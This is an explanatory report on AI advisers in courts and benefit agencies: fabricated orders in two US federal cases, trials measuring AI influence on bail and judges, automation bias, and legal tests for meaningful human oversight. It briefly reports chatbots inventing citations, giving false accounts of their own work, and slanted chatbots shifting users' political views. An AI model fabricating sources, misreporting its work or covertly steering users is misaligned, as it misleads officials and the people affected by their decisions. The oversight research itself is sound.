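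Some courts are adopting software made for judges. The Michigan Supreme Court, for example, uses Learned Hand, a system that summarises filings and drafts memos. In April 2025, the UK Judiciary's guidance *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* announced that judges in England and Wales could use Copilot Chat, Microsoft's private chatbot. The October version no longer mentioned it, and the law firm Hogan Lovells could not tell why. The Ministry of Justice also plans tools to search, transcribe and summarise material in the justice system.

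### How two faulty orders passed review

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented material. Both later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their staff had used AI.

In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for research in a securities case. The opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and said courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. Neals did not allow AI for legal research, but he had communicated this policy only orally. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and misquoted a law. Wingate said an early draft had gone onto the court's docket without the usual checks.

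These errors got through because several safeguards failed. The intern used ChatGPT despite Neals's ban and did not disclose it, so nobody knew that the research needed extra scrutiny. Wingate's chambers normally checked citations but did not do so for this draft. Both judges then issued documents without noticing that the contents didn't match the record. Someone would have had to read the rulings to catch the misreported outcomes, but could have caught the wrong plaintiffs without any legal research, by comparing the order with the case file.

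The parties' lawyers found the errors in both cases. A claimant without a lawyer, such as the care worker, would be much less likely to find such errors. The lawyers did not know where the errors came from. Wingate at first called them clerical, and the public learned about the AI only in October, after Grassley asked.

Both judges tightened their procedures. Neals put his AI policy in writing, and Wingate required a second clerk to review every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cited. Wingate's rule would catch errors even if a clerk concealed the use of AI, whereas a written ban depends on staff obeying it. In February 2026, a federal appeals court used a footnote to criticise a trial judge's use of AI. Judge Edith Jones, quoting Grassley, wrote that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not think it does, according to Legaltech Monitor's *In Opinion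 Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026).

### Should the judge have to tell the parties?

The main argument against disclosure is that judges have never had to reveal clerks' memos. The judge takes responsibility for the judgment, and the losing party can challenge the judge's reasons on appeal. Disclosing an AI adviser's memos would expose the judge's early doubts and could make her reluctant to explore an argument she might reject. It could also encourage parties to attack the tool instead of the judgment.

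A general duty to disclose would also be hard to apply. Ho and Martin note that Google now puts AI summaries above its search results, so almost any judge who looks something up online could have to disclose AI use. If every judgment stated that the court had used AI, the parties would learn no more from the statement than from a standing disclaimer. New York's advisory committee opposed making lawyers disclose AI use because lawyers must file accurate papers whatever tools they use.

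The argument for disclosure is that parties can't contest advice they never see. Suppose the tribunal's adviser tells the judge that the care worker's hours were normal for her profession, and the judge agrees. The judgment explains why 15 extra hours are not exceptional, but doesn't mention that the adviser found only the ruling against her and missed the two in her favour. She could challenge the conclusion on appeal, but a short reply before the judgment might have corrected it.

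The comparison with law clerks is also weaker than it looks. A clerk can tell the judge which cases they read and why they left others out, but a model's account of its own work may be false. The company behind the model may have an interest in the case. Thousands of judges may use the same model, whereas a clerk works for one, so parties in other cases may already have found a weakness that this judge doesn't know about. American defendants can usually see a risk score before the sentencing judge relies on it, as in *State v. Loomis*, and it would be odd to give them less access to a model's written recommendation.

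Some judges have disclosed their use of AI voluntarily. Newsom wrote in his trampoline opinion, "I just want people to know that I did this." In 2025, Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's tax tribunal disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents for a procedural ruling. He said the matter suited AI because he was deciding it on paper and did not have to judge any witness's honesty. Like the Colombian judge, both put the disclosure in the decision. That helps an appeal court and the public, but the parties cannot correct the advice before the judge relies on it.

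Disclosure could raise or lower public trust. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh on how the public views judges who use AI, in which Black participants rated AI-assisted decisions as notably more legitimate and fair than White and Hispanic participants did. A court that conceals its AI use to protect its reputation may therefore misjudge how people would react, and it risks a worse reaction if the use is discovered later.

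The stronger case is for a duty to disclose that depends on what the AI adviser contributed. A judge who asks for a list of shifts and checks it against the records shouldn't have to tell the parties. If the adviser supplies a new fact or legal argument, or recommends that the care worker lose, the judge should show the parties the question and answer and let them respond, or else disregard the advice. Judges may object that they could ask a clerk for the same recommendation in private. That objection would be stronger if courts had tested the system as thoroughly as a judge gets to know a clerk, and had published the results.

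Such a duty would still rely on judges to report their own use, and judges may not know what their staff have done. Automatic records like Brazil's would help. The court could keep each record confidential and open it to an appeal court if a party pointed to a specific sign of error, such as a quotation that doesn't exist. It could also publish which systems its judges use, for which tasks and with what error rates. The care worker would then know what to look for in the judgment without seeing the judge's private questions.

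## How far does AI advice change what officials decide?

An official who agrees with an AI adviser might have reached the same decision alone. Experiments can separate agreement from influence by randomly choosing which officials, or which cases, get the advice.

### Measuring influence

A public body can measure how much its AI adviser influences officials by running it on every case but showing them the advice in only a random half. In the other half, officials' decisions show how often they would have agreed with the advice anyway.

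- Influence = agreement with visible advice − agreement with hidden advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. A fixed formula turned each person's ratings on the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor risk score, into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases but not in the other 943.

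The judge agreed with 75.5% of the visible recommendations and 69.9% of the hidden ones, so seeing a recommendation raised agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 2 and 10 points. The 75.5% agreement rate alone could suggest a much larger influence, because the judge usually made the recommended decision even without seeing the recommendation.

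The recommendation could change the outcome only in the 30.1% of cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. If the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, it changed about 19% of those decisions (5.6 / 30.1).

Seeing the score raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52% in cases where the recommendation was bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where the recommendation was release. These shifts largely cancelled out, so comparing only the overall rates would have missed the score's influence. The judge required bail in 25.2% of all cases without the score and 25.6% with it.

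### Whether the advice improved bail decisions

To judge whether the advice helped, researchers need to know which decisions were right, but they can't see what people required to post bail would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that researchers can still use a randomised trial to estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with the advice and those made without it.

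Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the judge releases 750 of them without bail. Without the score, 600 of those released stay out of trouble and 150 don't. With the score, 620 do and 130 don't, so the judge wrongly releases 20 fewer people. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 more of them in the group with the score, so 20 fewer faced bail unnecessarily. In total, the judge made 40 fewer errors with the score, although nobody knows how many errors remain.

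In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the decisions the judge made with the score and those made without it. The judge did not always follow the score's recommendations. Doing so would generally have made the decisions less accurate, partly because the judge would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

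The trial involved only one judge, who saw the recommendations in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that such a design can affect the influence it is meant to measure. A judge who wants to treat similar cases alike may ignore a score because half the cases lack one, or may start to imitate it in those cases.

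In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the advice only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, the advice will seem to have no effect in a trial that shows it in half the cases, but the same judge would follow it every time after a full rollout. In other models, judges respond less if the system labels too many people as high-risk or if they see it make mistakes. Raji and Liu tested these models in simulations, so we don't know whether the Wisconsin judge behaved this way. A better trial would include many judges and randomly vary how often each one sees the advice.

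*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from other American courts. In a randomised trial in Polk County, Iowa, the PSA led to more lenient decisions and more very harsh ones. Travis County, Texas, detained fewer people before trial after it began to provide risk scores for 75% of defendants. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies initially found that risk scores slightly reduced confinement, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the 11 studies with a high risk of bias. Another study estimated that about half of the practitioners who had to use such a tool complied only formally and often made decisions that didn't fit its results.

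### When human review adds errors

Public bodies often rely on an official to catch an AI system's mistakes, but the official may also reject sound advice. Suppose a ministry's system recommends paying or refusing housing benefit in 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker who reviews them all corrects 30 of the errors but wrongly overrides 45 sound recommendations, which leaves 115 wrong decisions.

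- Errors after review = 100 − 30 + 45 = 115

The ministry would have made fewer errors by following the system every time. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Only 30 of the 75 overrides (40%) were right.

The ministry shouldn't necessarily stop the reviews, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the caseworker corrected 30 wrong refusals and made 45 wrong payments. If a wrong refusal does 20 units of harm and a wrong payment does five, he prevented 600 units and caused 225.

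The 115 errors also aren't enough to tell whether the system helped him. If he would have made 150 errors on his own, he did better with the advice. He accepted 70 wrong recommendations, but if he would have made 50 of those mistakes anyway, the advice caused only 20. A public body therefore has to compare the results of the official alone, the system alone, and the two together.

Worledge and colleagues made this comparison in their trial of the default-judgment assistant for Los Angeles, in which 66 law students checked debt cases. The table gives accuracy on five of the seven legal requirements.

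| Requirement | Students alone | System alone | Students with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the system were slightly more accurate than the system alone, though chance could explain the difference. On the last requirement in the table, they lost most of the system's advantage over students without it. This requirement also shows why accuracy isn't enough. In 18 reviews, the creditor requested more than it was entitled to. Students with the system caught 17 of these, and students without it caught 11. Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups because the assisted students also wrongly rejected a few more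 valid requests. A court might accept a few needless rejections to stop creditors from collecting too much.

The trial may not predict results in the real court. When a student ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, so some mistakes may have come from slowness rather than poor judgment. Students without the system were also stricter than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, although the researchers found six that it should have rejected.

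### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

A much larger trial took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and training on how to use it in their work.
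- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

Targeted training greatly increased use. Judges who received it submitted about 212 prompts on average, compared with 25 for those who had access but took only the general course.

Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. The median district's share, about 20%, was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year than a share of zero, or 6.3% of the average. This estimate comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups, and it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the training's.

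The gain is surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the 20% of judges with the tool and training, each would have had to resolve about a third more cases (6.3 / 20). Yet each sent JudgeGPT only about 200 prompts in 40 weeks, or about one for every five cases, since an average judge decides more than 1,000 cases in that time. The trained judges may have helped their colleagues, or districts where more judges volunteered for the programme may have improved for other reasons. The result held up when the researchers left out one region at a time and when they compared it with randomly reshuffled assignments, but they had only one year of data after the training.

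Faster work did not lead to more appeals. The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance. This is a limited test of quality, because it covers only appeals within the trial courts and does not measure how many were justified. Data on reversals by higher courts may not be available for several years.

The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Its choices matched those of Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. So the opinions probably did not get worse, although the test can't show whether the judges reached the right outcome.

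None of these results measures how often JudgeGPT changed who won a case, but the chat logs provide some indirect evidence. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the conclusion or the content and asked JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated part of the substance, for example by asking what the right decision was or having JudgeGPT write the reasoning with little input.

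If that share also applied to the judges with targeted training, each sent about 40 delegating prompts in 40 weeks, or one for every 25 cases. Fewer cases may have been affected, because a judge may send several prompts about one case or reject the answer. Even so, a busy court system could have thousands of cases in which JudgeGPT proposed the outcome or the reasons.

### Selective use and political slant

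Officials may follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three Dutch experiments. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

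The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the pattern may return as memories of the scandal fade.

Officials who follow advice selectively can make unfair decisions even when the advice treats everyone equally. Suppose the ministry's system wrongly recommends refusing 100 citizens and 100 migrants. If a caseworker corrects 30 of the errors about citizens but only 10 about migrants, 70 citizens and 90 migrants wrongly lose benefits. Virginia's courts may have had a similar problem. According to Nielsen and colleagues, judges there departed from risk scores in favour of young defendants and against Black defendants.

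Overrides can also improve decisions if the official has better information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova and colleagues found some judges who made better bail decisions than an algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predict misconduct. A public body should therefore check what happens after overrides before trying to reduce them.

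For legislators, the greater risk may be politically slanted advice. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had about 300 Americans talk to a chatbot while they formed opinions on political topics and divided a city budget. Some versions of the chatbot were liberal and others conservative. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own. Participants who knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Unlike the readers of Xu and colleagues' slanted health summaries, these participants could talk to the system and had to make a choice.

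A system designed to persuade could have a larger effect. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. An AI adviser has a different task, and legislators have colleagues and staff who can dispute its advice. These results are a reason to test advisers for slant, but they do not show how many votes an adviser would change.

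### How strong automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it. People may follow wrong advice, as the caseworker does if he refuses the care worker because the system applied the wrong average. They may also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as he does if he overlooks a missing payslip when no warning appears.

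The bias depends on the task and on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Professional background may matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The comparison adjusted for age, trust in AI, performance in practice rounds and other factors, but it does not show whether military training made the cadets more careful or the academy attracts more careful people.

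Judges who use risk scores have shown little sign of automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override these scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. In one laboratory study they reviewed, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

This evidence is only partly reassuring about language models. A bail judge can ignore a risk score and still finish the case quickly, but a caseworker who rejects a refusal letter drafted by a language model has to write a new one. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this extra work could lead caseworkers to accept mistakes. A language model also gives arguments, which may be harder to dismiss than a number.

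### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

An explanation can help an official find a mistake, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied more on wrong advice when the system explained it in free text or highlighted the factors behind it. This can happen even if the explanation accurately reflects how the system reached its advice, because people may take the fact that reasons are given as a sign that the advice is good.

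*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. If the explanation links to three payslips, the caseworker can check the average in a minute. But if it gives two paragraphs on why the care worker's hours were not exceptional, he would have to research the question himself to know whether they were right.

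Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of how racially biased the AI supposedly was. They asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. The participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The researchers invented the recommendations and generated the charts with random numbers so that they could control both.

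The recommendations were equally likely to be right or wrong, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about half. Participants agreed with 58.9%, which suggests that the advice changed about 18% of the decisions in which they would otherwise have disagreed (8.9 / 50). The figure for the Wisconsin judge was about 19%, although the judge agreed with 75.5% of the recommendations. Similar degrees of influence can therefore produce very different rates of agreement.

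With the charts, agreement fell to 56.6%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time, so the study found no clear evidence that the charts reduced automation bias. Overall accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions. Participants found the version with charts harder to use. When asked about the bias, they correctly identified its amount in only 65% of answers and its direction in 60%.

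Daish and colleagues reported that the charts made decisions fairer, but their measure may exaggerate the improvement. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The average gap fell from 27 points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. However, each participant made eight decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. If participants were right 60% of the time for both groups, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions did not matter, but these expected gaps suggest that the different numbers could explain most or all of the improvement.

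The study doesn't show how experienced parole officials would respond to accurate charts about a real system. But it does suggest that a public body shouldn't rely on a general warning about bias, even a detailed one, because it has the same weakness as a standing disclaimer.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Researchers have tested some of the remedies more directly than others. Some experiments measured whether people accepted wrong advice, while others measured how people used a tool or how fast they worked.

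| Remedy | What the experiments found | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT more, and a larger share of their prompts concerned editing and summarising | Whether they rejected more wrong advice |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | People relied less on wrong advice | Whether officials with heavy caseloads would take the first decision seriously |
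| Highlighting the source text | Law students worked 30% faster with no measured loss of quality | Whether readers overlook what the system did not highlight |
| Evidence that is easy to check | People relied less on wrong advice | How to help with questions that have no single answer |

In Pakistan, the targeted training warned judges about invented citations and had them practise checking answers against sources. Compared with judges who had access to JudgeGPT but took only the general course, these judges used it more for editing and summarising and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to detect. But they also submitted more than eight times as many prompts. Even if training had halved the share of prompts that delegated substantive work, the trained judges would still have sent about four times as many such prompts. A public body that trains its staff should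 therefore monitor both how much they delegate and how well they do it.

A more direct way to reduce over-reliance is to have the caseworker record whether he thinks the care worker's hours were exceptional before he sees the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* studies language models, but it cites earlier research which found that this reduces over-reliance in people. It probably works because the official has to think about the case before the system suggests an answer.

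Recording the caseworker's first answer before he sees the advice also lets the ministry measure how the advice affects his daily decisions. Suppose his first answer differs from the advice in 200 of 1,000 claims, and he changes it to match in 50. Experienced staff can then check whether those 50 changes were right. If 35 were improvements and 15 were mistakes, the advice reduced his errors by 20. Without the first answers, the ministry would know only that his final decisions matched 850 recommendations.

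A drawback of requiring officials to give their own answer before seeing the system's is that it takes extra time. Worledge and colleagues' system saved law students about a quarter of their time, partly because they didn't have to search the files for each fact. They would lose much of that saving if they had to finish the search before seeing the system's answer. Some officials might also enter a careless first answer to get to the advice sooner. The ministry could therefore require a first answer only for discretionary questions, such as whether hours were exceptional, and let the system find payslips and calculate averages straight away.

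AI highlighting saves time without replacing the original text. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students assess legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both, or neither. Highlighting alone cut the time by about 30% without lowering quality on any measure. Summaries alone made no difference, and students who got both were slower than those who got only highlighting.

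The experiment did not test whether students would follow a wrong recommendation, and a one-sentence summary is much shorter than officials usually need. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools. How the software selects passages also matters. In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

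For the care worker, highlighting has one advantage over a summary. A caseworker who sees regulation 8 highlighted on the original page may notice regulation 9 directly below it, whereas a summary of regulation 8 would leave it out. The caseworker could still skip everything that isn't highlighted, so the ministry should test for this by giving caseworkers files in which the decisive passage isn't highlighted.

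The ministry can also make it easier to disagree with the system. If the caseworker can accept a recommended refusal with one click but has to write a page to reject it, he has a reason to accept doubtful advice when he is busy. The ministry could require the same short explanation either way and provide drafts of both letters on the screen, so that paying the care worker would take him no longer than refusing her.

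## When does advice become the decision?

A caseworker who accepts 98% of an AI adviser's recommendations on housing-benefit claims still has formal authority over every claim. The system is advising him if he reads each file and happens to agree, but it in effect decides the claims if he clicks "accept" without reading. Several laws and court rulings are meant to distinguish these situations, but they don't all classify him the same way.

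### Five legal tests

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In guidance finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of the article, under which a single human click would take a decision outside the rule.

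The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) went further in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score is a decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Since software alone produced the score, the decision was also solely automated, whatever the bank's staff did afterwards.

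The CJEU wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation of its calculation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A ministry would normally need such a law. The safeguards must at least let the claimant ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

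The EU is now revising this rule. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states removed a proposal to weaken Article 22 from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, likewise describes a draft that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions, but would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position in October and that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own.

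In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS risk score, which comes from a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

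The court also required written cautions with every score. They warn judges, for example, that the vendor keeps the weights secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the vendor still provides limited documentation of how COMPAS works.

The independent-factors test is easy to pass. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody can check such a claim for a single case. An AI adviser that writes text makes the test even easier to pass, because it can supply the independent factors along with the recommendation.

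Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, uses a different test to decide which federal AI systems need extra safeguards. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

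The EU AI Act lists high-risk systems by purpose, including those used for benefit claims. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption can cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improvements to something a person has already finished. It never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation.

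The table applies each test to the caseworker as if it were binding on his ministry.

| Test | Are the recommendations more than advice? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" automated | Only if his review is a token gesture | The ministry needs a law with safeguards |
| SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | Probably, if advice to refuse almost always leads to a refusal | The same, but for the recommendation itself |
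| *Loomis*, not determinative | Not if he states independent grounds for each refusal | Without such grounds, a court could set the refusal aside |
| M-25-21, "principal basis" | Almost certainly | Testing, monitoring, oversight and appeals |
| AI Act, material influence | Yes, and at a 50% acceptance rate too, because the system profiles claimants | The duties for high-risk systems |

The SCHUFA result is the least certain. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as making the bank staff's involvement irrelevant, which would mean the caseworker's signature doesn't help the ministry. But the judgment concerned a score that one organisation sent to another. A ministry that runs its own system can explain how it works, so the loophole that worried the CJEU is smaller. A court might then treat only the refusal as the decision and ask how carefully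 the caseworker reviewed the claim. Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score. A claimant would therefore need evidence of how closely caseworkers follow the system, and usually only the ministry has it.

### What a 98% acceptance rate shows

An acceptance rate means little without the system's error rate. Suppose a caseworker receives 1,000 recommendations and rejects 20. If 100 of the recommendations were wrong, the caseworker accepted at least 80 wrong ones.

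- Largest share of errors he can have caught = 20 / 100 = 20%

If only 20 recommendations were wrong, he may have caught all of them, in which case the same 98% would reflect perfect review of a good system.

The official's overall acceptance rate can also differ from his acceptance rate for recommended refusals. Suppose the system recommended paying 850 claims and refusing 150, and he overrode it 20 times. If all 20 were recommendations to refuse, he accepted 87% of the recommended refusals (130 / 150). If all 20 were recommendations to pay, he accepted every recommended refusal. The CJEU looked at what happened to applicants with poor scores, so a court applying SCHUFA should ask for the acceptance rate among recommended refusals.

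A legal limit on the acceptance rate would therefore be a mistake. If the law treated anything above 95% as automated, caseworkers could comply by rejecting a few sound recommendations each week. The ministry could learn more about whether they review claims by mixing 50 files with known wrong recommendations into their normal work. A caseworker who catches 40 of them is clearly reviewing the claims, even if he accepts 98% of the genuine recommendations. If he catches only five, he isn't reviewing them, and his signature adds little to the system's recommendation.

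### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate to the risk, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
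- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the public body that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These duties will apply to benefit systems from December 2027. Overseers must be able to correct the system, but the duties set no minimum number of errors for them to catch. Knowing about automation bias may not help overseers much either, since experiments have found that people still follow wrong advice when correcting it takes extra effort.

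In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they fail. People are generally bad at the oversight these policies require, because they miss the system's errors and override some of its good advice. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt without fixing it. It also lets the agency that chose the system and the vendor that built it blame the front-line official when something goes wrong.

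Suppose the ministry's system would wrongly refuse 500 people a year and caseworkers correct 100 of these refusals. The ministry can truthfully tell parliament that a person reviews every refusal, yet 400 people still wrongly lose the benefit. This is an improvement if caseworkers working alone wrongly refused 600 people a year before the system was introduced. But if they wrongly refused only 200, the promise of oversight has helped to justify a system that doubled the number of wrongful refusals.

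The strongest reply to Green is that removing human review would leave the flawed system in place, and the 100 people whose refusals caseworkers corrected would lose that correction. Software that reads only the file also can't detect some mistakes, such as a payslip that belongs to another person with the same name, so somebody must have the power to act when the claimant points them out. Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers to manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards. People can also review AI advice well under the right conditions. In the Los Angeles trial with default judgments, law students who had the system were more accurate than those who didn't, and they caught most of its mistakes.

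Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit this evidence for public review and approval. The reply above is a good argument against abolishing human review, but he does not propose that. The Los Angeles trial provides the kind of evidence he wants, although its students had more time per case than the court's staff do. A ministry could comply with Article 14 and also meet Green's demand by testing whether its caseworkers catch planted errors before launch and publishing the results.

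### What real authority would need

An official has real authority over a recommendation only if she can find out when it is wrong and act on that. The caseworker would need at least five things to do this.

- Time. If he needs 15 minutes to read the payslips and both regulations, he can review 28 claims in a seven-hour day. A target of 100 claims a day leaves him about four minutes for each.
- Competence. He has to know that regulation 9 exists and when it applies. He should also regularly decide some claims without the system, so that he doesn't lose the skill.
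- Access to sources. He needs the original payslips and the full regulations, not just the passages the system selected, and he must be able to call the care worker and ask about her hours.
- Freedom to disagree without penalty. A manager who has to approve every rejection but no acceptance makes agreement the safe choice. So does a performance review that counts overrides as errors.
- A record of overrides. The ministry should log each one with its reason and what happened on appeal, and check a sample of acceptances too. Otherwise it can't tell good judgment from stubbornness.

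These conditions depend on one another. A well-trained caseworker with four minutes per claim will miss regulation 9, and one with plenty of time may still accept a refusal he doubts if overriding it would count against him with his manager. Meeting the conditions also costs money. Reviewing 50,000 claims a year at 15 minutes each takes 12,500 hours, the work of about eight full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours a year. A ministry that bought the system to cut those eight jobs can't also say that its staff review every claim properly. An honest alternative would be to let the system approve simple claims, under a law that allows this, and give caseworkers enough time to review the recommended refusals.

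### Why perceived fairness does not show control

People may not notice when an official lacks real authority. Earlier research found that people see machine judges as less fair than human judges. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. The decisions came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

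Adding a human reviewer eliminated this fairness gap, even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the recommendation. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which announced a talk on the work, describes one version of the study in which the judge's review was either thorough or brief. The reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn that such results could encourage "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate.

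This supports part of Green's argument. If a brief review gets about as much approval as a thorough one, a government that mainly wants public acceptance has little reason to pay for the thorough one.

The ratings can't show whether the human had real control, because participants judged descriptions of procedures and could not know whether the judge would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Suppose two tribunals use the same system, and one judge reads every file while the other signs whatever appears on the screen. Observers may rate the tribunals as equally fair, though only the first judge would find the care worker's missing regulation. Real control depends on what the judge would have done if the advice had been wrong, so measuring it requires planting errors in the advice or having judges decide some cases without it.

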